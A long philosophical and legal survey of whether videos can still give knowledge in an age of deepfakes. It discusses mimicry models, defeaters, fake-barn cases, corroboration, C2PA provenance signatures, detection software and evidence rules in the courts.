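Even a high share of accurate images may not be enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million has excellent reason to think it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* raises this difficulty for the idea that we can learn from videos simply because sophisticated deepfakes are improbable.

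### Whether fakes need honest recordings

Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that fakes can't destroy trust in recordings because they depend on it. A milk snake's bands, which resemble a coral snake's, protect it only while predators fear coral snakes. Similarly, if people stopped taking photographs and videos as signs of what happened, deepfakes would deceive nobody and would vanish. They therefore expect honest images and fakes to settle into a stable mixture.

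Such mixtures occur in nature. In *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022) report an 18-year survey of harmless sea snakes in New Caledonia. Each of the three colour forms gained newcomers in years when it was unusually rare and declined when it was unusually common. No similar process has to regulate the number of deepfakes, but forgers have less to gain from a trick that everybody expects.

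A stable mixture of honest and fake signals may still be worth very little to the animals that rely on it. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a model in which males are of high or low quality and can display to females. It follows from the paper's numbers that 25 males in every 100 are of high quality. All of these display, and so do a third of the other 75, which makes 25 honest displays and 25 fakes. A female scores 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one, and 1 for refusing. If she accepts a male that displays, she scores 1 on average, the same as if she had refused. The display carries information, because it raises the chance that a male is of high quality from 25% to 50%, but females are no better off than if no male displayed.

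The mixture is stable because females accept only half of the displays. A low-quality male loses half a point by displaying and gains one point if he mates, so on average he breaks even. If fewer males cheated, females would accept more often, and low-quality males would again gain by cheating. Suppose instead that a low-quality male lost only a tenth of a point by displaying, and a high-quality male lost even less. By the same reasoning, cheats would break even when females accepted one display in ten. The share of fakes would be the same, but females would turn away nine out of ten honest males as well.

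Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, found the same tendency in a game where offspring signal to a parent that they need food. In their computer simulations, mixtures of honest and deceptive signallers evolved much more often than perfect honesty, which supports the prediction that honest signals and fakes will coexist. But as the cost of signalling approached zero, the mixture moved towards a state in which the parent never responds. These models are very simple, and their receivers, unlike people, can't ask who sent a signal or look for a second one. Even so, they show that fakes may fail to crowd out honest signals while the honest signals achieve almost nothing. People with genuine recordings would bear much of the loss, and ants can be in a similar position. In *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian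 Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, lizards that had learned to avoid a well-defended ant started eating it again after eating harmless ants that resembled it.

Some fakes don't depend on trust. Hyska notes that the makers of pornographic deepfakes may want to titillate or humiliate, and that neither requires anyone to think the video is real. The White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong humiliated her even among people who took it for a meme. If nobody believed any video, people would still make fakes like these, and some would be realistic enough to mislead anyone who came across them without the original label. Snakes offer a partial parallel here too. Davis Rabosky and colleagues found that, where they could determine the order, banded mimics evolved only after coral snakes had arrived, so the mimics did depend on the original signal. But the California mountain kingsnake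 has the bands even though it lives where there are no coral snakes.

Other fakes are useful because they destroy trust. Harris describes a propaganda strategy, usually associated with Russia, of putting out many incompatible stories until people hesitate to believe anything. A milk snake would lose its protection if predators stopped paying attention to bands, but a government that wants people to ignore a genuine video of its soldiers committing a crime would benefit if people stopped trusting videos.

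## Defeaters: whether the possibility of fakery takes knowledge away

A government may want people to distrust genuine videos, but they may not have good reason to. Optimists can argue in three ways that deepfakes don't give them one, each involving defeaters, which are reasons that remove or weaken a justification. They can deny that the mere possibility of a fake is a defeater. They can accept that it is one, but say that viewers have always faced defeaters of this kind. Or they can welcome defeaters, because what viewers already know counts mostly against the fakes. These arguments don't all fit together, because an optimist who relies on defeaters to protect viewers from fakes can't also say that defeaters are hard to come by.

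### The mere possibility of a fake

One reply to Descartes's doubt about the deceiving demon is dogmatism, a view that the philosopher James Pryor defended in 2000. If it looks to you as if it is raining, you are justified in believing that it is, unless you have a specific reason to think otherwise, such as a film crew outside with a hose. Nobody has any evidence that there is a demon, so the bare possibility of one changes nothing. An optimist could say the same about video:

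1. By default, we are justified in believing what a recording shows.
2. Only evidence can take this justification away. The mere possibility of a mistake can't.
3. That a recording might be a deepfake is a mere possibility.
4. So we are still justified in believing what it shows.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no optimist seems to have defended it for video in quite this form. Harris comes close in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, where he says that genuine videos vastly outnumber deepfakes. If one clip in 1,000 is fake, a viewer who stops believing clips will lose 999 true beliefs for every false one she avoids. He allows that this wouldn't apply to viewers who doubted the right videos.

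Diamantis and colleagues argue that the usual replies to Descartes don't work for video. The authors assume a future full of costless, perfect fakes, which they call "deepest fakes", and a courtroom where both sides have strong motives to use them. They think doubts about video under those conditions are in some ways harder to answer than Descartes's. One of the usual replies, dogmatism, fails in their view because people have evidence that deepfakes exist.

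Another reply to Descartes is that a real world explains our experience better than a demon does. Stop signs look red to nearly everyone every day, and drivers who stop at them live longer. A demon would need a very odd motive to arrange all this. The reply works less well against deepfakes, because a forger's motive is usually easy to guess, especially in a lawsuit.

Other philosophers reply that the demon is too remote a possibility to matter, because the world would have to be very different for one to exist. Diamantis and colleagues contrast the demon with the case of a woman at a rave who thinks she is hearing her favourite band. She could easily have taken a hallucinogen and mistaken a second-rate cover band for the real one. Someone who learns about the world only from video, in an age of deepest fakes, is more like her than like Descartes. They add that a demon would keep his illusions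 consistent, whereas two videos of the same event can contradict each other. When they do, at least one must be wrong, and nothing in either video shows which.

This is a good answer to the argument from mere possibility if fakes are common. If they are rare, it is much too strong to say that evidence of their existence defeats the credibility of all digital media. Everyone knows that hallucinations exist, but you can still learn that it is raining by looking out of the window. The woman at the rave is in a worse position because she knows that drugs are plentiful there.

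Diamantis and colleagues also notice a paradox. People learn about deepfakes partly from digital media, so trusting those media gives people a reason to distrust them. But the paradox doesn't seem serious, since anyone can find out how easy it is to make a convincing fake by making one.

Carlson thinks that the possibility of a fake can take knowledge away, even without evidence that fakes are common. He relies on the underdetermination principle, which holds that your evidence justifies a belief only if it supports that belief more strongly than it supports incompatible alternatives. Suppose you see a medium-sized black bird and believe it is a crow. If you noticed nothing else about it, your evidence supports the belief that it is a raven just as strongly, so your belief isn't justified. Now suppose you watch what looks like a recording of a politician incriminating herself, and you couldn't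 tell it from a deepfake. According to Carlson, even if the recording is genuine, it supports the claim that she said those things no more strongly than the claim that somebody faked them.

But you usually have more evidence than the look of the bird. If you know there are 1,000 crows for every raven in your area, you have an excellent reason to think you saw a crow. A viewer who knows that people hardly ever fake clips of a certain kind has a similar reason to think such a clip is genuine. So Carlson's argument also seems to depend on how common fakes are, or at least on how common the viewer has reason to think they are.

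In 2021 Carlson himself conjectured that the probability of a real event producing a recording had risen more than the probability of a fake, in which case the likelihood ratio of recordings had gone up. By May 2019, people were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. His conjecture could have been true at the time, but the trend can't continue indefinitely, because a probability can't be greater than 1. If half of all real bribes already produce a video, that share can at most double, while the share of false rumours that produce one can grow a thousandfold if it starts small enough, now that fakes are so cheap to make.

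Carlson thinks deepfakes differ from the demon in ways that matter. John Locke and others held that we can safely ignore the demon because everything would seem the same to us, and we would act the same way, whether or not he existed. But a fake video released on the eve of an election can change how people vote, even if somebody exposes it two days later. On the other hand, people built the internet and can change it, whereas they can do nothing about a demon.

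So the argument that the mere possibility of fakery doesn't take knowledge away works against people who offer nothing except that possibility. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander on trial who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying the voice could be a clone. This is a poor reason to discount the video if such fakes are rare and nothing else suggests one, but a better reason if they are common.

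### Old reasons for doubt

Suppose the optimist accepts that deepfakes are a real reason for doubt. She can still say that it isn't a new one:

1. Viewers have always had reasons to doubt recordings, because people could stage them, edit them or give them false captions.
2. Recordings gave viewers knowledge anyway.
3. Deepfakes are another reason of the same kind.
4. So recordings can still give viewers knowledge.

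Harris argues along these lines in his essay on why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict, as does Habgood-Coote when he presents manipulated photographs as a precedent. Describing their point in terms of defeaters is this report's reconstruction. Harris mentions that Stalin had his political enemies airbrushed out of official photographs. He says this should make us hesitate to take historical photographs at face value, but doesn't justify doubting all of them.

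Pessimists can grant that this kind of doubt is old but reply that there is now much more of it. Suppose that one clip in 100 used to be misleading and that one in three is now. The viewer's reason for doubt is still that clips like this sometimes mislead, but the confidence she is entitled to has fallen from 99% to about 67%. If more doubt of a familiar kind never mattered, no amount of fakery could matter.

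Historians of Stalin's era know whose photographs to distrust, so they can doubt official Soviet pictures and mostly trust family albums. Now that nearly anyone can make a deepfake, it is harder to tell which sources to doubt.

The older methods also tended to leave evidence behind. If someone gives an old clip a false caption, the original is usually still online, where a fact-checker can find it and show what happened. If someone hires a lookalike, the lookalike may talk. A clip generated from a text prompt has no original to find and no actor who could talk. So the fact that nobody has exposed a video is weaker evidence that it is genuine than it was in 2010.

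The conclusion that recordings *can* still give knowledge withstands these objections, but it is modest. Whether they do depends on how often they mislead, and premises about what has always been possible can't establish how often that is.

### What viewers already know

Many optimists have more confidence in viewers. They point out that nobody watches a video with an empty mind:

1. Most false videos that could do serious harm show something surprising.
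2. Viewers often have evidence against surprising claims, such as what they know of a person's character. They may soon hear a denial as well, or notice that no reputable outlet has reported the event.
3. This evidence defeats the justification that the video gives.
4. So reasonable viewers will not believe most harmful fakes.

Sorell comes closest to this argument when he writes that deepfakes "do not trump all other sources of evidence". He adds that many deepfakes of the same candidate would probably make each one less credible. Harris also holds that a video's strength as evidence depends partly on the audience's background beliefs. Neither sets out the whole argument, so this version is again a reconstruction.

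Judging a video by what one already knows about the speaker works well in some cases. In December 2020 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed an "alternative" Christmas message in which a deepfake of Queen Elizabeth II said she would like to appear on the TV dance contest *Strictly Come Dancing*. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) points out that anyone who had watched one of her real messages would quickly have noticed that this was out of character. Suppose a viewer thought there was one chance in 1,000 that the Queen would say such a thing, and that such a video was 100 times as likely to appear if she did say it as if she didn't. After watching the video, the viewer should be only about 9% confident that she said it.

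But the same reasoning applies to surprising recordings that are genuine. In 2019 photographs appeared of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, in brown make-up at an "Arabian Nights" party at a school where he had once taught. Trudeau had made diversity one of his causes, so many people would have thought this out of character too. Suppose a viewer also thought there was one chance in 1,000 that he had done this, and that the photographs had a likelihood ratio of 100. She should have been about 9% confident that they showed what they seemed to, and would probably have dismissed them. But the photographs were genuine, and Trudeau admitted it the same day.

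If the likelihood ratio had been 10,000, the viewer should have been about 91% confident in both cases, and she would have been wrong about the Queen and right about Trudeau. With a ratio of 100, the reverse is true. So background knowledge does protect viewers from surprising fakes, and it protects them better as recordings become weaker evidence. But viewers can then no longer learn surprising truths from recordings alone, which is what worried the pessimists.

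Denials do little to separate the two kinds of case, because guilty people also deny things, as Nixon did over Watergate. If innocent people always deny an accusation and guilty people do so nine times out of ten, a denial should lower the viewer's confidence only from about 9% to about 8%. An admission like Trudeau's is far more informative, but it depends on the accused person's honesty.

The silence of the press can be much better evidence, as in Goldberg's example of someone who would have heard by now if a war had broken out. Suppose that within a day, reputable outlets confirm 90% of true stories about famous people and wrongly confirm 2% of false ones. A day of silence should then reduce the viewer's confidence from about 9% to about 1%. Silence means little in the first hour, when the outlets will have confirmed hardly anything, true or false, or when the video shows people the press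 rarely covers.

Fakes that don't surprise the viewer are a different problem. In *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, published by Justice Everywhere, Mark Satta, an epistemologist at Wayne State University, describes falling for two such fakes in December 2025. One was a picture of President Trump using a walker. Satta had already read credible reports about Trump's bruised hand and swollen ankles, so the picture fitted what he knew, and he kept scrolling.

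The other, a few days later, seemed to show Vice President JD Vance shouting at his wife. There were already rumours about the marriage, and Satta had a low opinion of Vance. But the picture was grainy, and it occurred to him that this would make it easy to fake. He searched online and found that the fact-checking site Snopes had reported it as fake. Vance had joked that he always wore an undershirt when he went out to have a loud fight with his wife. Satta then realised that a vice president was unlikely to wear a plain white undershirt to what looked like an expensive restaurant. He checked the picture of Trump only after this, and it also turned out to be fake.

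Satta had all the background knowledge he needed to doubt the picture of Vance, but he didn't use it until the image's graininess made him suspicious. The graininess could also have reassured him, as poor sound reassured people who heard the secret recording of Harvey Weinstein. He never saw a correction of either picture in his feed.

Satta says that these two fakes had no discernible effect on what he did, although he can't tell how much they contributed to his general impression of the two men. An optimist might say that unsurprising fakes do little damage because they tell people what they already think, but they can still turn a suspicion into a conviction. If someone thinks a rumour is 80% likely to be true, a video with a likelihood ratio of only 10 should make her about 98% confident. People often act at 98% confidence when they wouldn't at 80%.

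The argument also assumes that viewers' background beliefs are knowledge. Sorell points out that they may instead be conspiracy theories, which explain away damaging information as the work of malicious people. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, similarly warns that people can reject unwelcome but accurate information by assuming that it might be a deepfake. These beliefs also count against the video. Philosophers disagree about whether an unjustified belief can defeat a justified one, but it can prevent someone from acquiring the justified one.

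### Fake barns and lucky beliefs

According to an argument that grew out of a well-known example by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a viewer may not know that an event happened even if she watches a genuine video of it, believes what it shows, and has no reason to doubt it.

Henry sees a barn while driving through the countryside and believes that it is a barn. The area is full of façades that look like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn. His eyesight is good, his belief is true, and he has no defeater, since he has never heard of the façades. Yet most epistemologists say he doesn't know that it is a barn, because he was lucky not to be looking at a façade.

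Duncan Pritchard explains this verdict with a safety condition. On his view, someone knows something only if her true belief is safe and significantly due to her own abilities. A belief is safe if the same basis would not lead her to a false belief in any close possible world. A possible world is a way things could have gone, and it is close if not much would have to be different. Henry could easily have looked at the next building along and formed a false belief, so his belief is unsafe.

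Pritchard distinguishes how close a possible world is from how probable it is, and uses this to explain why the holder of a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose. Only a few numbers would have to come up differently for the ticket to win, so the world in which it wins is close even though it is improbable.

Taylor Matthews applies this to video in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*. He imagines a radiologist, Derek, examining a batch of scans for lung cancer. A hacker has added deepfake tumours to every scan except one. Derek happens to pick that one and correctly concludes that there is no tumour. He has done his job well, but he would have been wrong about any other scan. Matthews also imagines twins, Casey and Adam, who have so far watched only genuine videos on YouTube. All the videos that Adam might easily have watched instead are genuine too, but YouTube has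 been recommending perfect deepfakes to Casey. In Matthews's view, Derek and Casey don't have knowledge, for the same reason as Henry.

He then reduces the fakes to one in Derek's batch and one among Casey's recommendations. He argues that Pritchard must still say that neither of them knows, because on Pritchard's account what matters is how close the mistake is, not how probable it is. But our situation is very similar, since almost anyone who watches videos online could easily come across one sophisticated deepfake. So Pritchard's account seems to imply that we know hardly anything from online videos. Matthews thinks the same worry could extend to audio. In 2020, a bank manager in Hong Kong reportedly transferred $35 million because fraudsters had cloned the voice of a company director. On this reasoning, a manager who takes a genuine call from a director may not know who is speaking.

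Matthews takes this as a problem for Pritchard's account, since we depend on videos too much to accept that they give us no knowledge. He considers some possible replies. Pritchard could measure risk by probability, but then he would have to say that people know their lottery tickets will lose. Or he could say that deepfakes will make people suspend judgement and so form no false beliefs. They then wouldn't violate the safety condition, but they wouldn't learn anything from videos either.

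Matthews's treatment of the cases with a single fake is odd. He thinks Pritchard would probably say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn if there is only one façade in the area, because that landscape is so unlike one full of façades. But we should judge how close a mistake is from Henry's actual situation, where he could easily have looked at the one façade. If a single deepfake is enough to deprive Casey of knowledge, a single façade should be enough to deprive Henry of it. That seems very harsh, which suggests that the problem is the strictness of the safety condition, not anything special about deepfakes.

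A great deal also depends on what counts as the same basis. If Casey's basis is watching videos online, she could easily form a false belief on that basis. If it is watching football highlights on the league's own channel, she probably couldn't. Matthews considers a related reply on Pritchard's behalf, that viewers pay attention to where their videos come from, so the fakes in less reputable places don't make their beliefs unsafe. Sorell makes a similar point against Fallis. He thinks it matters whether deepfakes circulate in places that he or his sources look at, and that fakes on the Moon or on servers in Antarctica would matter much less to someone in London.

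Matthews answers that fakes are becoming harder to tell from genuine videos, even for professionals. In the experiment that inspired the example of Derek, radiologists failed to identify fake tumours 90% of the time, and 60% of the time even after they knew there were fakes. He adds that if people lose trust in videos, videos will provide weaker justification.

The point about radiologists doesn't really answer the reply, because someone who relies on a source doesn't have to tell fakes from genuine videos herself. Suppose Henry has a guide who knows the area and points out only real barns. If Henry believes only what the guide tells him, his beliefs are safe, however many façades there are and however good they look. A broadcaster that checks its footage can do the same for a viewer, but only for the videos she gets from it. Most people also see clips that friends or algorithms choose for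 them, and those are more like the barns Henry spots for himself.

If a reliable broadcaster shows one fake in every 1,000 videos, its viewers could easily have been watching that one. On Pritchard's strict safety condition, their beliefs would still be unsafe and therefore not knowledge, just as the holder of a lottery ticket can't know that it will lose. So the reply about sources works only if knowledge can tolerate a small risk of error.

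John Greco's account, which Matthews also discusses, allows this. Greco thinks that an ability exists only relative to an environment, and that someone has it if she would *almost always* succeed there. If there are a great many deepfakes, Casey can't learn from videos by watching them, so she doesn't know what the genuine ones show. If there is only one, she has the ability and knows what they show. This fits what most people would say about ordinary life, but Greco then has to explain why someone who believes that her lottery ticket will lose doesn't know it, since she would also almost always be right.

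In several studies, many people without philosophical training said that people like Henry do know that they are looking at a barn. Matthews suspects that they would be less generous about deepfakes, because the examples are more realistic and leave less for readers to fill in, but he offers no experiment to support this. If the people in those studies are right, a lucky true belief can be knowledge, and a viewer with no defeater can still gain knowledge from a genuine video. If Greco is right, whether she does depends on how many of the videos she might have watched instead are fake. That number is probably small for someone who watches only the evening news, and much larger for someone who gets her news from a feed of short clips.

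## Corroboration, provenance records and courts

A viewer who can't tell a genuine clip from a fake by looking at it may still be able to find out what happened in other ways. This gives optimists an argument that doesn't depend on fakes having flaws:

1. A recording is usually only one of several pieces of evidence about an event.
2. A forger controls the recording but not most of the other evidence.
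3. So people can often check a recording against the other evidence, even if it is a perfect fake.
4. So perfect fakes will not stop people from learning from recordings.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because a check that is possible may still be too slow or expensive for anyone to carry out.

### Whether recordings were ever the only backstop

Rini argues that the possibility of being recorded keeps speakers honest. Habgood-Coote suggests that testimony has always had another check, because people can compare what different witnesses tell them. Suppose a manager lies about what she promised at a meeting of six people. The honest witnesses' accounts will agree if they remember the meeting, but anyone who backs up the lie has to settle the details with her in advance. Police question suspects separately for this reason. People can compare accounts without a recording,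 so deepfakes do not remove this check.

Agreement among witnesses is good evidence only if they are independent. In 1973 John Dean, a former White House lawyer, testified that President Nixon had taken part in the Watergate cover-up. Until a White House tape confirmed his account, anyone comparing testimony had to weigh his word against that of Nixon and several loyal aides.

In *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, Sorell argues that Rini exaggerates how much of our testimony is kept honest by recordings. Suppose Adam leaves a voicemail claiming to be hard at work when he is in a bar. The message is a recording, but it does little to keep him honest if only a casual acquaintance will hear it. Now suppose a security camera films him walking drunkenly to his car, and the police then stop him. He has good reason to admit that he has been drinking, but Sorell thinks this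 is probably because of the police's powers and the penalties for drunk driving, rather than the footage. On his view, recordings matter mainly when somebody disputes a speaker's claim, as in criminal trials and journalists' investigations.

This seems right about everyday conversation, but it doesn't address the cases Rini cares about most, such as those of Nixon and Junichi Fukuda, who were both disputing an accusation. A check that works only in disputes is still very valuable, and Sorell's argument doesn't show that it would still work despite deepfakes.

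Sorell also denies that recordings were ever an undisputed last line of defence. People faked photographs of ghosts and the Loch Ness Monster long before deepfakes, and a person wearing a hidden microphone can steer a conversation to get an incriminating answer. Millions of Americans watched the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 live on television, and many still deny or explain away what happened. Sorell questions how much more harm deepfakes could do if people already refuse to believe footage like that.

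One answer is that the footage persuaded other people. Sorell himself notes that prosecutors used recordings of the attack as evidence. Recordings that fail to persuade committed partisans can still persuade jurors, and deepfakes could weaken that evidence in court too.

His other reply to Rini is that a disputed tape could have unsettled the whole United States in 1974, when newspapers and television channels were all covering Watergate and mostly agreed on the facts, but that this would be much harder now that audiences are divided among partisan sources. But Rini's crises don't have to be national, since each audience could lose its trust in recordings separately, over different clips. A divided audience also makes it harder for a genuine recording to end a dispute, which makes recordings less useful for keeping politicians honest.

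### Checking a clip without judging its looks

Journalists and researchers can check recordings using maps, satellite images and other public material. They usually start by searching for the earliest copy of a clip, because people often pass off old videos as new by changing the caption. They compare buildings and road signs with maps to find out where it was filmed. Shadows and weather records help to establish the time. They also look for other people who were there and examine any data the camera stored with the file.

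A case from 2025 shows how much the work of corroborating a video relies on evidence outside the footage. On 23 March, Israeli troops killed 15 emergency and aid workers in Rafah, in southern Gaza. The Israeli military said that vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. About two weeks later, *The New York Times* published a video of a convoy of ambulances and a fire engine driving with their headlights and flashing lights on before gunfire begins.

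The newspaper obtained the video from a United Nations diplomat, not from social media, so there was no first upload to trace. The video was on the phone of one of the dead paramedics. The newspaper's journalists confirmed that the road was just north of Rafah and that the video dated from that morning. The first sunlight is visible, as expected soon after the convoy set out. A surviving paramedic, Munther Abed, also said that the vehicles had their lights on, and rescuers had already recovered crushed vehicles and bodies from the site. The Israeli military then said that its first account had been mistaken.

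A phone normally records the time, and often the place, in the file. Anyone can change these entries with ordinary software, so they are much better evidence when investigators have the phone. A careful forger could also have found the road on a map and looked up the time of sunrise, but couldn't have supplied the survivor or the wreckage, or made the military correct its account.

The difference shows up in the bribery example, where deepfakes left the viewer about 9% confident that the mayor took a bribe. Suppose investigators identify the restaurant in the video, and the rain outside its window matches the weather records. If 90% of genuine videos would pass these checks but only 10% of fakes would, the odds rise from 10:99 to 90:99, and the viewer should be about 48% confident. Once forgers start looking up the weather, 90% of fakes may pass too, and passing the checks will no longer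 raise her confidence. Suppose instead that a waiter with no connection to the person who posted the video says he saw the envelope. If such a witness would come forward in 30% of real cases and 1% of invented ones, his testimony alone should raise her confidence from 9% to about 75%.

Other recordings of an event used to corroborate a video almost as well as other witnesses did. Diamantis and colleagues cite an 1861 article by the writer Oliver Wendell Holmes about stereographs, pairs of photographs that look three-dimensional through a viewer. Holmes thought them more trustworthy than single photographs, because nobody could retouch both pictures so that they still matched. Now that one forger can try to make several matching videos and post them from different accounts, investigators have to establish that the accounts belong to different people who were at the event.

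Missing corroboration is stronger evidence of a fake for some events than for others. Hundreds of people would notice a bomb going off in the middle of a city, so if a handful of matching videos are the only trace of one, there is good reason to think someone invented it. The fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon in 2023 was quickly exposed for this reason. But nobody expects further witnesses to a bribe in a private office, so their absence shows very little.

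Checking also takes time. If a careful check takes four hours, ten people can check only 20 clips in a working day. Investigators therefore have to choose, and they pick clips that are already spreading. By then many people have seen the clip, and some of them will never see the result of the check.

### Signed records and labels

Genuine recordings would be quicker to verify if they came with proof of where they came from. The main attempt to provide this is a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera that follows the standard records when and how it took a picture, adds a short code calculated from the picture, and signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone with the right software can check the signature, and if someone has altered the picture, the code will no longer match it.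 Editing programs can add their own signed entries, so the file carries its history.

By late 2025 the standard was in use but far from universal. Leica had sold the first camera with it in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones signed every photograph taken with the built-in camera app. OpenAI attached signed records to Sora videos to show that AI had made them. But screenshots don't preserve these records, and many platforms strip them out. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with its record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in a description they had to open.

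There are also ways to get a false picture signed. In 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III would sign an image that included a picture the camera hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. Diamantis and colleagues point out that someone can more simply take a signing camera to the right place and film a screen playing a deepfake. The signature will be valid and the location correct, and better engineering may not prevent this. Even without such tricks, a signature shows that a particular device made a recording, but the scene may have been staged.

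A missing signature is weak evidence that a video is fake when few people's devices sign what they record. Suppose 2% of genuine videos are signed and no fakes are. The lack of a signature then makes a video only very slightly more likely to be fake. If 95% of genuine videos were signed, a missing signature would divide the odds that a video is genuine by 20. Signatures would therefore be much more informative if nearly everyone used them, but people with old phones, or with good reasons not to let their phones identify them, would find it much harder to get anyone to believe their recordings.

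Several governments have decided to require labels on fakes. China has required both visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on what their generators produce. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed giving companies more time to add marks for generators already on the market. A California law with the same starting date covers AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and later stages extend it to large platforms and camera makers.

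The United States has no general federal requirement to label deepfakes. Diamantis and colleagues report that a 2019 bill that would have required watermarks on them died in committee. Any broad restriction has to comply with the First Amendment. Labelling laws also do little about people who run downloaded models at home, and these people are more likely than most to want a fake to pass as genuine.

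### Why detection software doesn't settle the matter

Software that detects signs of fakery in a video doesn't need the forger's cooperation. But Harris argues in *AI or Your Lying Eyes* that it can't solve the problem by itself. Developers train detectors on existing fakes, so the detectors may miss future ones. Forgers can also use the detectors to improve their fakes, as they did when detectors looked for unnatural blinking.

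A fake that evades the software may then seem more credible than if no software existed. Harris cites an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the false headlines that had none. The same could happen with cheap fakes, since a detector may correctly label a misleading clip as not a deepfake.

Harris also worries about detectors flagging genuine videos by mistake. Suppose a platform receives a million videos, of which 1,000 are deepfakes, and its detector catches 99% of the fakes but also flags 1% of the genuine videos. It will flag 990 fakes and 9,990 genuine videos, so a flagged video has only about a 9% chance of being fake. This problem shrinks as fakes become more common. If half of the million videos were fake, 99% of the flagged videos would be fake, but by then forgers would have had much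 more practice at evading the detector.

Even an accurate detector is useful only if people believe it, and Harris notes that Americans' trust in the technology sector has fallen quickly since 2017. Many of the videos that matter most are political, and viewers may reject a result that goes against their side. He allows that a detector could still help by making people look again at a video. But this won't work once fakes are so good that looking again reveals nothing.

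His more unusual objection is that people who rely on detectors could lose their independence of judgement. He thinks people can rely on others and still think for themselves. A teenager in a strict religious community who decides to trust secular books does so, because her choice reflects her own beliefs and values. But most users of a detector won't know how it works or why they should trust it, and they will have to accept its result over what they see.

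Harris thinks doctors who use AI to read scans are better off than people who rely on deepfake detectors, because medical training can teach doctors how reliable the software is, whether a tumour is malignant isn't a political question, and the software deals only with particular kinds of data. A deepfake detector covers videos of every kind of event. Someone who relies on one has to accept that she can no longer trust a method that gave her many of her firmest beliefs.

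The detector may not be to blame for this. If she can't tell fakes from genuine videos, she already can't rely on her eyes, and refusing to use a detector won't change that. She could also choose a detector for its results in independent tests, as she might choose a newspaper for its record. Harris's objection is strongest against software that gives a verdict without reasons. When journalists publish the map and photographs they used to locate a video, a reader can follow the reasoning and sometimes find a mistake.

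### Courts and the deepest fakes

Diamantis and colleagues imagine "deepest fakes" that are free and undetectable. These would differ from genuine recordings only in that the events they show never happened, so to authenticate a recording, a court would have to establish the event that the recording was supposed to prove.

They reply that courts have always had this problem with witnesses. In one medieval ordeal, the accused carried a hot iron for nine paces, and the court inspected the burns three days later for a sign of God's judgement. After the Church withdrew its support for ordeals in 1215, juries took over. For centuries, though, courts barred witnesses they expected to lie, including criminal defendants, the parties to civil cases and atheists, which spared jurors many decisions about who was lying. Legislatures began to abolish these rules in the 1840s, and almost anyone can now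 testify before a jury.

Jurors can assess testimony even though people are bad at spotting liars, typically judging correctly about 54% of the time in studies. If a juror were equally accurate about lies and truths, her impression that a witness was honest should raise her confidence that he is telling the truth only from 50% to 54%. She does better in court because she learns much more than how the witness looks and sounds. A lawyer can ask him for details that a liar would have to invent on the spot, then compare his answers with what other people say.

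In 1881 New York's highest court compared photographs to painted portraits, which someone had to confirm as accurate. The Supreme Court of Georgia was less cautious a year later, when it allowed jurors to see a photograph of a murdered man's cut throat and said it could not imagine a more truthful witness than the sun. American courts still often treat a photograph as an illustration of a witness's testimony. They can also accept a recording as evidence in its own right if someone explains why the system that produced it is reliable, as when a technician describes a bank's security cameras.

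Diamantis and colleagues apply the lesson to a car crash. A woman filming her dog doing a trick happens to capture a car entering a junction on a green light. She testifies that she didn't notice the crash but that the video looks just as it did when she made it, and she produces the phone. Somebody could have made the same video from a text prompt, but a stranger with no interest in the case has no obvious reason to do that, save it to her phone and lie under oath.

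This example is convincing largely because of the dog owner. The paper also mentions a British custody case in which a mother used deepfake audio to make her former husband seem dangerous. She had an obvious motive to lie, and there might have been no independent witness to the conversation. If fakes are perfect and free, even a genuine recording will do little to help someone in her position, as with Fukuda's accuser.

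The authors largely accept this. They think jurors who come to distrust recordings in everyday life should bring that distrust to court, and that the system is working as it should when they do. They agree with Rini that recordings will become more like testimony but draw the opposite conclusion, that testimony and the methods for testing it can preserve the value of recordings as evidence. That may be enough to keep the courts running, but they could still decide more cases wrongly.

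The history of the courts is also less reassuring than the authors suggest. For centuries, courts barred witnesses they considered untrustworthy, apparently because they doubted that juries could handle conflicting testimony. The authors admit that courts still do little to check whether photographs have been altered.

Their search of American cases up to September 2024 found none in which a court had ruled that evidence on the record was a deepfake. But in September 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski of California dismissed a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. The supposed witness spoke in a monotone and kept repeating the same expressions. The case shows that judges can catch a clumsy fake, but nobody knows how many better ones have gone unnoticed.

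### The proposed American rules

Currently, a party who offers a recording in federal court only has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The jury then decides how much weight it deserves. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has worked on a possible deepfake rule over six meetings, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Its draft, Rule 901(c), would require a party who claims an item is a deepfake to offer enough evidence to support that finding. In earlier drafts, the other side then had to show the item was more likely than not genuine.

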